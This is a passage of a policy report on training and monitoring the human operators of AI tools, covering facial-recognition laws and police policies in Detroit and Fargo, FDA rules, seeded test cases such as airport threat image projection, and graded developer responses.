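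The FDA requires makers of one kind of AI to provide evidence that their user training works. In 2018, it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a specialist interpreting them. Makers of such software must supply a training programme on taking good pictures and test how it affects users' performance. The labelling must explain how the user's actions and training affect the results.

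Of the examples here, this rule most clearly requires a demonstration of skill, and a public authority checks the evidence before the product goes on sale. But only a sample of users demonstrates that skill, not every operator who later takes a photograph. The operator's task is also easier to teach than catching a tool's mistakes, because the operator only takes the picture and the software makes the diagnosis.

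None of this covers police software or most general chatbots, which aren't medical devices in law.

### State laws on police face search

Several American states regulate how police use facial recognition, and their laws address different parts of the problem. Virginia's 2022 law requires a policy on training and sets a minimum accuracy for the algorithm, based on NIST's tests. The accuracy rule does little about operators, since good products now score far above the required 98% on good photographs. Maryland's 2024 law requires training and bars police from using a match to establish probable cause unless they have additional, independently obtained evidence.

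Washington's 2020 facial recognition law may be the most useful to a careful developer. Agencies have to train the people who run searches and those who handle personal data from them, which should include a detective who only receives a name. Before using the software for decisions with legal effects, an agency has to test it in operational conditions and take reasonable steps to follow the developer's guidance. A developer's advice on probe images or minimum scores therefore carries some legal weight in Washington, while a customer elsewhere may be free to ignore it.

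The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who have identified a suspect through facial recognition from holding a line-up unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The provision is part of a wider act on eyewitness identification, which took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

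The rule does not depend on anyone's skill at comparing faces. It would have required the officer who pursued Robert Dillon in Florida to have evidence beyond a 93% score before showing a witness Dillon's picture. But the rule doesn't define "other evidence", so an officer might argue that living nearby or having a similar criminal record is enough. It also doesn't mention training, and it wouldn't have protected Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, because police themselves compared their photos with the culprit's.

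All these laws are hard to enforce. A defence lawyer can challenge a line-up that broke the rule only after learning that police ran a face search. Lawsuits such as those in Reno and Kentucky can punish a department afterwards, but only if the person arrested learns about the search and can afford to sue or finds help.

### Detroit after its settlement

Detroit's police kept arresting the wrong people for years after adopting a policy against relying on facial recognition matches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that, from 2019, they could search only in cases of suspected violent crime or home invasion, and could not arrest anyone on a match alone. Officers still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

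In June 2024, Detroit settled with Robert Williams over his wrongful arrest. As Yu and Wessler explain, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, and they need independent evidence before they hold a line-up. The city agreed to train officers on the technology's risks and to review every case since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, whereas most police departments decide for themselves whether they are following their own rules.

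The number of searches then fell to almost nothing.

| Year | Searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The settlement probably contributed, because a match is less useful to a detective who has to find independent evidence before using it. But the figures can't isolate its effect. Searches had already fallen by a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and the 2024 figure includes almost six months before the settlement. Woodruff's lawsuit and its publicity may have made officers cautious. Detroit also stopped paying for its own facial recognition after 2022 and can use the Michigan State Police's system instead, which may be less convenient.

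Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, which is a real gain for people who might have been arrested. They don't show that officers have become better at judging the matches they get. No arrest by Detroit's police after 2023 is on the ACLU's list from April 2026, but the department has run so few searches that this says little. In 2023, one of 100 searches led to a known wrongful arrest. If the risk had stayed at one in 100, the chance of no wrongful arrest in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have been

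0.99³⁷ ≈ 69%

So a clean record over those two years would be likely even if the training had taught officers nothing.

The fall in searches may also have lost the department useful leads, though nobody has published how many. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, sees the low number of searches as a success and wants police to keep the technology for "the last resort". That makes sense if most of the searches police gave up were unpromising, but the totals don't show whether they were.

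### Fargo's policy

After Lipps's arrest became public, the Fargo Police Department wrote a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), dated 25 March. Under it, detectives may send pictures only to approved intelligence centres, not to other police departments or private services. They should also submit all the probe images from an incident, which in Lipps's case might have put the surveillance photos into the search along with the fake ID.

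A supervisor has to approve each request. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor also checks that independent evidence supports the match. Officers have to record what they did to confirm the person's identity. The policy's examples include interviews, phone data and the kind of bank records that cleared Lipps.

Detroit and Fargo each wrote rules in response to their own mistakes, and each city's rules leave a gap that the other's cover. Fargo's policy doesn't mention line-ups, so an officer could plausibly count a witness's choice of the suspect's photo as independent evidence, as the officer in Dillon's case apparently did. Detroit's restriction on line-ups prevents this but doesn't address a search that used the wrong picture. Neither city's rules would have reliably protected Kimberlee Williams, because the Anne Arundel detective doesn't seem to have known that her name came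 from facial recognition.

Fargo's policy states that officers "should" receive training and demonstrate their knowledge, which is weaker than the "shall" it uses for documenting every search. A coordinator has to confirm that authorised users have completed the planned course, which covers automation bias and the principles of comparing faces, but the policy sets no pass mark. The state intelligence centre's request form includes questions about the case number and the suspected crime, but not about whether the officer has had any training.

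The policy also calls for the department itself to review searches and case outcomes each month. It doesn't require the department to share the results with the public or the software's supplier.

### Objections to strict requirements

Critics of training rules can reasonably object that certificates measure attendance. GAO counted people who had finished courses, and the evidence that short courses improve face matching is weak. A test partly answers this objection because it excludes people who can't do the task, however much training they have attended. But it can't show how people who pass will work on a busy day six months later. For habits such as asking which picture a search used, requiring officers to record the answer in the case file may achieve more than another hour of teaching, and a supervisor can check the record.

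Strict requirements can also reduce a supplier's sales. If every department followed the Marshals Service's example, Clearview would lose 97% of its accounts, although it might charge more for each one. Detroit spent about $2.4 million on facial recognition between 2017 and 2022 and has spent nothing since. A developer that insists on tests could lose customers to one that offers a free trial, which would make the public no safer.

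Clearview has less reason than most suppliers to fear losing customers by requiring a test. Its sales documents describe it as the "sole provider" of its combination of features, including a database of more than 50 billion images from the internet, and North Port planned to buy from it without seeking competing bids for that reason. It could probably require a 12-minute test without losing many customers. Where suppliers compete closely, a law that applies to all of them works better, because no company loses business by complying.

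Small deployers have a more serious complaint, which is that training costs too much. If an officer's time costs $60 an hour, sending ten officers on a 24-hour course like the FBI's would cost $14,400, more than North Port pays for its first year of Clearview. A four-hour course would cost $2,400 but leave less time to practise comparing faces. The cheapest way to keep the longer course is to train fewer officers. Two could take it for $2,880 and run searches for everyone else.

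Several small departments could also share a trained unit, as Fargo does with the state's intelligence centre. But this separates the person who runs the search from the detective who acts on the result, as in all four arrests described earlier. The unit should therefore send the probe image and a warning with every name, and the detective should be able to ask how sure the unit is of the match.

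Clinics are less able to restrict an AI tool to a few trained people. A police department may need a face search a few times a month, but a clinician may consult an AI tool for every patient. If only a few trained clinicians used the tool, most patients wouldn't benefit from it. Hospitals and clinics therefore have to train nearly everyone who treats patients, or buy tools that need less training.

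### Banning a use outright

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. Yu and Wessler argue that officers keep making the same mistakes despite years of warnings and departmental policies. The evidence on operators strengthens their case. People are poor at rejecting lookalikes, and those harmed by the errors never agreed to take the risk. Nobody routinely measures how poor operators are at this task, and a ban doesn't require anyone to verify their competence.

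The main reply is that careful searches solve serious crimes. GAO describes one case in which investigators took a suspect's face from images of child sexual abuse and found a possible match on social media. That match and other evidence led them to a man who received a 35-year sentence. In another case, the ATF was investigating an arson attack on a police car, and a match led to a profile with a phone number. Investigators got a warrant for the phone's location data, which placed the suspect at the scene. These examples came from the agencies, so they don't show how often searches succeed. But the second is a good model of corroboration, because location data doesn't depend on what a person looks like.

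A ban can also be easy to avoid. Fargo's police had no facial recognition software when they had Lipps arrested, so a ban on owning it would not have prevented the arrest. An effective ban also has to cover results from other departments, banks and casinos, and officers can only obey it if they know where a name came from. Police who give up face search will rely more on other methods, including witnesses, who also make mistakes.

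The EU has banned only a few uses of facial recognition. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. It also prohibits police from using the technology to identify people live in public places, with exceptions for some serious crimes and threats. These bans mostly concern privacy and surveillance, and they still allow a detective to search a mugshot database, where the detective could misjudge the result.

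To prevent wrongful arrests, a partial ban on police use of facial recognition seems better supported than a complete one. Police could still run a search, but they could not hold a line-up or request a warrant until they had evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face. Detroit and Indiana have each adopted part of this. If the law also requires police to disclose the search, a judge can check the case file for such evidence without knowing how well the detective compares faces.

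A developer can impose a ban too, by refusing to sell. Amazon stopped letting police use its face recognition software in 2020. This kept Amazon's product out of investigations, but police could still buy face recognition software from Clearview.

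## Monitoring operators after release and acting on what is found

A developer that keeps selling to police departments or hospitals can watch how they use the tool and step in when something goes wrong. How much the developer can see depends mostly on whose computers run the tool and who built the operator's interface.

### What a developer can observe

| Arrangement | Input quality | Time spent | Acceptance and override | Searches per user |
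|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted product | Yes | Yes | If operators record decisions in it | Yes |
| Access through another company's product | Yes, one request at a time | Rarely | Rarely | If that company passes on user IDs |
| Software on the customer's machines | If the customer sends logs | If the customer sends logs | If the customer sends logs | If the customer sends logs |
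| Openly released model | No | No | No | No |

None of these arrangements lets the developer see whether operators corroborate a result, or what arrest or treatment follows. Logs from a hosted face search could show that an officer submitted a blurred picture, looked at the results for eight seconds and marked the first candidate as a possible match, but not whether the officer then asked for bank records to corroborate it.

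Anthropic works under both of the first two arrangements, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the difference. In its own coding product, Claude Code, the company can follow a session from start to finish, including what users approve and when they interrupt. When other companies' software uses its models through the API, Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It had Claude classify each action by whether a person seemed to be involved, and 73% were classified that way. The true share could be lower, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none, or higher, because a person may review the work later in the customer's own software. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered really took place.

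When the software runs on the customer's machines, a developer can include a tool that lets the customer measure how well its operators perform. Rapiscan Systems, which makes X-ray machines for baggage, includes a function that compares how many test images each screener finds, and the customer's supervisor controls the settings. A supplier of face search software could include a similar function and use the contract to require monthly totals from the customer. With an openly released model, which anyone can download and run, the developer learns only what people choose to publish or report.

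### Skill measured from transcripts

Chatbots provide some of the richest data, because users type their reactions into the product. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied 26,958 English-language ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The users were anonymous and had free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. AI models did the grading:

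1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in each conversation for 17 signs of skill, such as refining a request over several messages, and 7 signs of its absence, such as passively accepting answers. It rated the user's skill as high, moderate, low or minimal.
2. The same model rated the difficulty of the task from 1 to 5.
3. Three models marked signs of how the conversation was going, such as a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 used these marks to decide whether anything had failed. It called a failure visible if the user gave an overt sign of it, invisible if not, and mixed in some other cases.

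Potts and Sudhof removed 5,989 conversations that came from a viral recipe for image prompts and from what looked like an automated agent in a gaming chat. The main results come from the other 20,969.

| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible share of those failures | 59% | 12% |
| Invisible share | 22% | 86% |
| Mixed share | 19% | 2% |

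Skilled users had more failures, probably because they attempted harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 compared with 1.5 for less skilled users. After adjustment for difficulty, conversation length and subject, more skilled users were more likely to succeed.

Multiplying the rows gives the share of all conversations with each kind of failure:

- Visible: 0.64 × 0.59 ≈ 38% for the most skilled, 0.24 × 0.12 ≈ 3% for the least skilled
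- Invisible: 0.64 × 0.221 ≈ 14% for the most skilled, 0.24 × 0.856 ≈ 21% for the least skilled

The least skilled users were more likely than the most skilled to leave with a failure they had shown no sign of noticing, but the most skilled made thirteen times as many complaints. A developer who used complaint counts to judge which users had more trouble and needed more help would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order.

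The reversal depends on how one counts the mixed failures. If they count as partly invisible, the figures become 26% for the most skilled and 21% for the least skilled. The firmer result is the share of failures that users visibly reacted to, 59% against 12%, which roughly corresponds to the catch rate. To calculate this share, a developer has to find failures without relying on complaints, for example by grading a random sample of conversations.

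Part of the difference follows from the definitions, because the grader treated pushing back as a sign of skill, and pushing back also makes a failure visible. Someone who sends only one message can hardly push back. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, graded 100,000 earlier conversations, of which 63% contained only one user message. They found that 79% of failures were invisible overall, but only 50% in conversations with more than one message. The skill ratings also apply to conversations rather than people, so the same user might look highly skilled when debugging code and unskilled when asking for a recipe.

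The machine grading is another weakness. Two models given the same summary of signs agreed 94% of the time on whether a failure was visible, invisible, mixed or absent. Agreement fell to 86% when they worked from the conversations, and both models can be wrong even when they agree. Nobody checked what users did afterwards, so a conversation counts as an invisible failure even if the user noticed the mistake without saying so and looked up the right answer.

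The chatbots were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini. To see whether this mattered, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the earlier one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that means little here because none of the users could reply to the new answers.

### What approvals and interruptions reveal

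In its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of skill in 9,830 conversations from one week in January. It could look for only 11 of the 24 behaviours on its list, because the other 13 happen outside the chat. One of the 13 is considering the consequences of sharing what the AI produced, the kind of judgement a detective needs before passing on a name.

When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a program, users gave it more detailed instructions but checked it less in the chat. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Users may have trusted the work because it looked polished. They may also have checked it in ways Anthropic couldn't see from the chat, such as running the program or showing the document to a colleague.

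Experience seems to help. PPC Land reports that in Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after the analysis adjusted for task, model and country. Some of the difference could be because people who get poor results stop using Claude.

Experienced users also supervise differently. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them were still watching. A developer who saw only the permission figures would suspect growing complacency. Experienced users may have interrupted more because their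 tasks were harder, and the figures don't show whether they stopped the right actions.

Approval rates are a poor guide to the catch rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the program's requests for permission. Suppose that 2% of requests are dangerous. A user who rejected every dangerous request and 1% of the safe ones would approve about 97% of requests, and so would a user who approved every dangerous request and rejected 3% of the safe ones. The first user's catch rate would be 100% and the second's would be zero.

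To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature that replaces most of these approvals. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes never changed. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

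### Seeded cases in live work

Airports have planted test cases among real ones for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the American aviation regulator's plan to show screeners fictional images of guns at random and record their responses. The method is called threat image projection. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, and the company has supported the British programme for over 20 years.

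It works in four steps:

1. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately says whether it was planted.
3. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records each planted threat as found or missed, which gives a hit rate for each screener.

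This does more than measure performance. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and planted threats give screeners something to find.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether the hit rate reflects how well people find real threats. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. In nearly 1,200 of these tests, a screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. The hit rate is therefore informative, but screeners found a smaller share of the items in covert tests than of the planted images. A screener who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones.

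A developer of face search software could test police units by planting ordinary-looking requests in which the culprit is missing from the candidate list. The unit would either name someone or reject every face, and the software would reveal the test before the result left the unit. A radiology tool could show an old scan with a known diagnosis, along with a real mistake the tool had made, and withdraw the case before anything reached a patient's file.

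Some planted cases should contain correct output, as in tests before release. The airport's system didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues could measure only misses.

Suppose a group of operators catches 30 of 60 planted errors. Its catch rate is 50%, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.13

so the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%. The margin is wider if a few people supply most of the answers, as in tests before release. Judging individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a first indication, as long as the images weren't too easy. It took roughly 160 to 320 before the score was reliable enough to have consequences for the person.

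Many police departments could never collect 60 planted cases, because that takes 2,000 cases in total if 3% are planted. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya see about 1,000 patients a day and would reach 2,000 in two days, but Detroit's police ran nine searches in all of 2025. A department like Detroit's would do better to give its officers an openly announced set of test cases once a year, and the developer could pool the results from many departments.

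### When seeding is unsafe or unethical

Seeding is unsafe if someone might act on the planted case before the software withdraws it. For example, a false sepsis alert could draw a team away from a patient who really has sepsis.

It is also wrong to plant a bad output about a real person. A wrong diagnosis for a doctor's current patient could do harm even if it were corrected a minute later, and sending a detective a stranger's name could start another case like Angela Lipps's. Planted cases should be invented or long closed, and any faces in them should be those of volunteers.

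Seeding can also teach people to dismiss real alarms. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted one. A nurse who had seen several test alerts might mistake a real one for another test, so hospitals should test responses to emergency alerts in simulations. Operators in any setting should know that some cases are planted, as the screeners at the European airport did, but not which ones.

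### Outcome reports, incidents and audits

Seeded cases measure the operator's decision but not its consequences. To track those, the developer needs the deployer's records. A police department could report, for a random sample of its searches, which candidate the detective pursued, what independent evidence there was, whether an arrest followed and how the case ended. A hospital could report the tool's advice, the clinician's decision and the final diagnosis.

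Police reports of this kind have a gap. Detectives usually learn whether a match was right only if they pursue it, and nobody finds out about the ones they rejected. The reports can therefore show what share of accepted matches was wrong, but they can't show the catch rate. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and its operators accept 95% of its correct outputs and catch half its errors. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

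0.05 / (0.855 + 0.05) ≈ 5.5%

If a tool were right 95% of the time and operators caught none of its errors, the share would be 5.2%. A developer who had only the outcome reports could hardly tell these two groups of operators apart, but seeded cases would immediately show the difference.

A developer also needs to hear about individual incidents, but a customer facing a lawsuit may not want to report one. Defence lawyers, patients and people who were arrested should therefore be able to report incidents directly to the developer, which can also search news reports and court filings. A single incident can expose a danger that nobody had tested for, such as a search that uses only the photo on a fake ID. The developer can then warn every customer about it.

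Outside auditors can see records that a deployer won't send to a supplier. They can pull closed cases at random and look for corroboration, much as the Government Accountability Office compared agents' training records with their searches. They can also test the whole chain of people involved, as covert tests at airports do by covering hand searches and pat-downs as well as X-ray images. A police version might, with the chief's consent, follow an invented case up to the point where a detective would ask for a warrant. That would be expensive, and many chiefs would probably refuse.

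### The FDA and real-world performance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to ask for monitoring of medical AI but has not settled what it should involve. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance from January 2025, under which manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA still planned to issue the final version.

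The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) comes closer to the problem of operators. The agency says that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in real use, and it lists user behaviour among the factors that can change performance. It asks which designs and training keep use safe, what should trigger further evaluation, and how companies protect patients' privacy. The document proposes no policy. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring again in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI.

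The practical work is at an early stage. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, is to help the FDA track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help develop a method. The FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices, and Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that regulators have no central way to follow them after deployment. There is little earlier evidence to build on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

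Much of this work is about "drift", a change in a device's performance when, for example, a hospital starts to see different patients. A change in the operators can look the same. If a sepsis tool's results get worse, the model may be failing on new patients, or the nurses may have stopped responding to its alerts. No one can tell which unless hospitals record what staff did with each output. Monitoring costs money, and Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that the recent shift towards real-world monitoring in the UK, the EU and the US will help only if governments enforce and fund it.

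### Privacy, surveillance of staff and gaming

Usage data can contain patients' symptoms and suspects' faces, so people may reasonably object to a software company reading it. Anthropic has its models read the conversations, and its researchers see only summaries of large groups. This protects users but makes the results somewhat less accurate. Staff couldn't check Claude's judgements by reading the underlying data, and the system drops any activity that too few customers share, so a dangerous habit at a single police department would be among the first things lost. Makers of police and hospital software could instead calculate each rate on the customer's machines and collect only the totals. After an incident, someone has to examine the case itself, but the deployer can remove the names first.

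Staff may object that managers can use the same numbers to watch and punish them, and some airports do reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates. In the final six months of the period that Buser and colleagues studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted images for a score reliable enough to justify consequences. A developer needs only group figures, and individual results can go to a trainer for feedback. A person with a worrying score should take a proper test before losing any duties. Results should not be completely anonymous, because that would also protect an operator who keeps endangering people.

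The third objection is that people learn to beat the measure. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with it inside a bag. Screeners could learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding guns. Hit rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images.

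Replacing the easiest images often and checking the scores against covert tests help. An AI developer can avoid most artificial-looking test cases by planting its tool's own past mistakes. Other measures are easier to manipulate. An officer can make "time spent" look better by leaving a candidate list open during a break. A manager can raise the catch rate by telling everyone to reject more, so the acceptance rate has to appear beside it.

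### Graded responses

Before blaming operators for a fall in catch rates, a developer should compare the rates across its customers. If they fall everywhere after an update, the update is the likely cause. If they fall at one hospital while others with the same version hold steady, something has probably changed in that hospital's staff, patients or workload.

If the problem does lie with the operators, the response should depend on how serious the danger is and how sure the developer can be. One workable scheme would be:

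| Response | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A weak sign, such as more poor probe images, very short viewing times or one low score on planted cases | An explanation or a return to normal |
| Retraining | A group's catch rate is clearly below the pass mark twice in a row | Passing on new planted cases |
| Restricted features | Retraining fails, or an incident involves a particular feature | Passing, or a new procedure that an auditor has checked |
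| Suspension | Serious harm is likely to happen again, or the customer hides incidents or fakes results | An independent review |

A group should count as "clearly below" the pass mark only if its whole margin of error is below it. Suppose the pass mark is 45%. A group that catches 30 of 60 errors has a range of 37% to 63%, so the result is inconclusive and the developer should plant more cases. A group that catches 18 of 60 has a range of 18% to 42% and has failed. When there are many customers, some of these failures may be bad luck. If 500 departments all had a true rate exactly at the pass mark, about 12 would seem clearly below it in any one round. Requiring two low results in a row would reduce that to fewer than one.

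Retraining should end with a test, as it does at many European airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that screeners who fall below the minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

Restrictions can be narrow. After an arrest like Lipps's, the supplier could stop the department from exporting a name without the probe image. If officers keep choosing lookalikes, it could lock the minimum similarity score at a high value or limit searches to a few people who have passed a test.

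The developer should investigate a wrongful arrest immediately but shouldn't suspend the department automatically, because that would give customers a strong reason not to report wrongful arrests. Suspension is appropriate when a department makes a second arrest without corroboration or conceals the first. If more people are in immediate danger, the developer should suspend the department first and investigate afterwards.

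Switching off a hospital's tool can itself harm patients, especially if clinicians depend on it. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urges buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management.

The developer can't always carry out these steps itself. With a hosted product, it can turn off one feature for one account. If operators reach the model through another company's product, the developer may only be able to cut off the whole company, including its careful users, unless the contract obliges that company to act. When the software runs on the customer's machines, the developer can withhold updates or refuse to renew the licence, but the old version may keep working. After an open release, it can publish a warning and a better version, but people can keep using the copies they already have.
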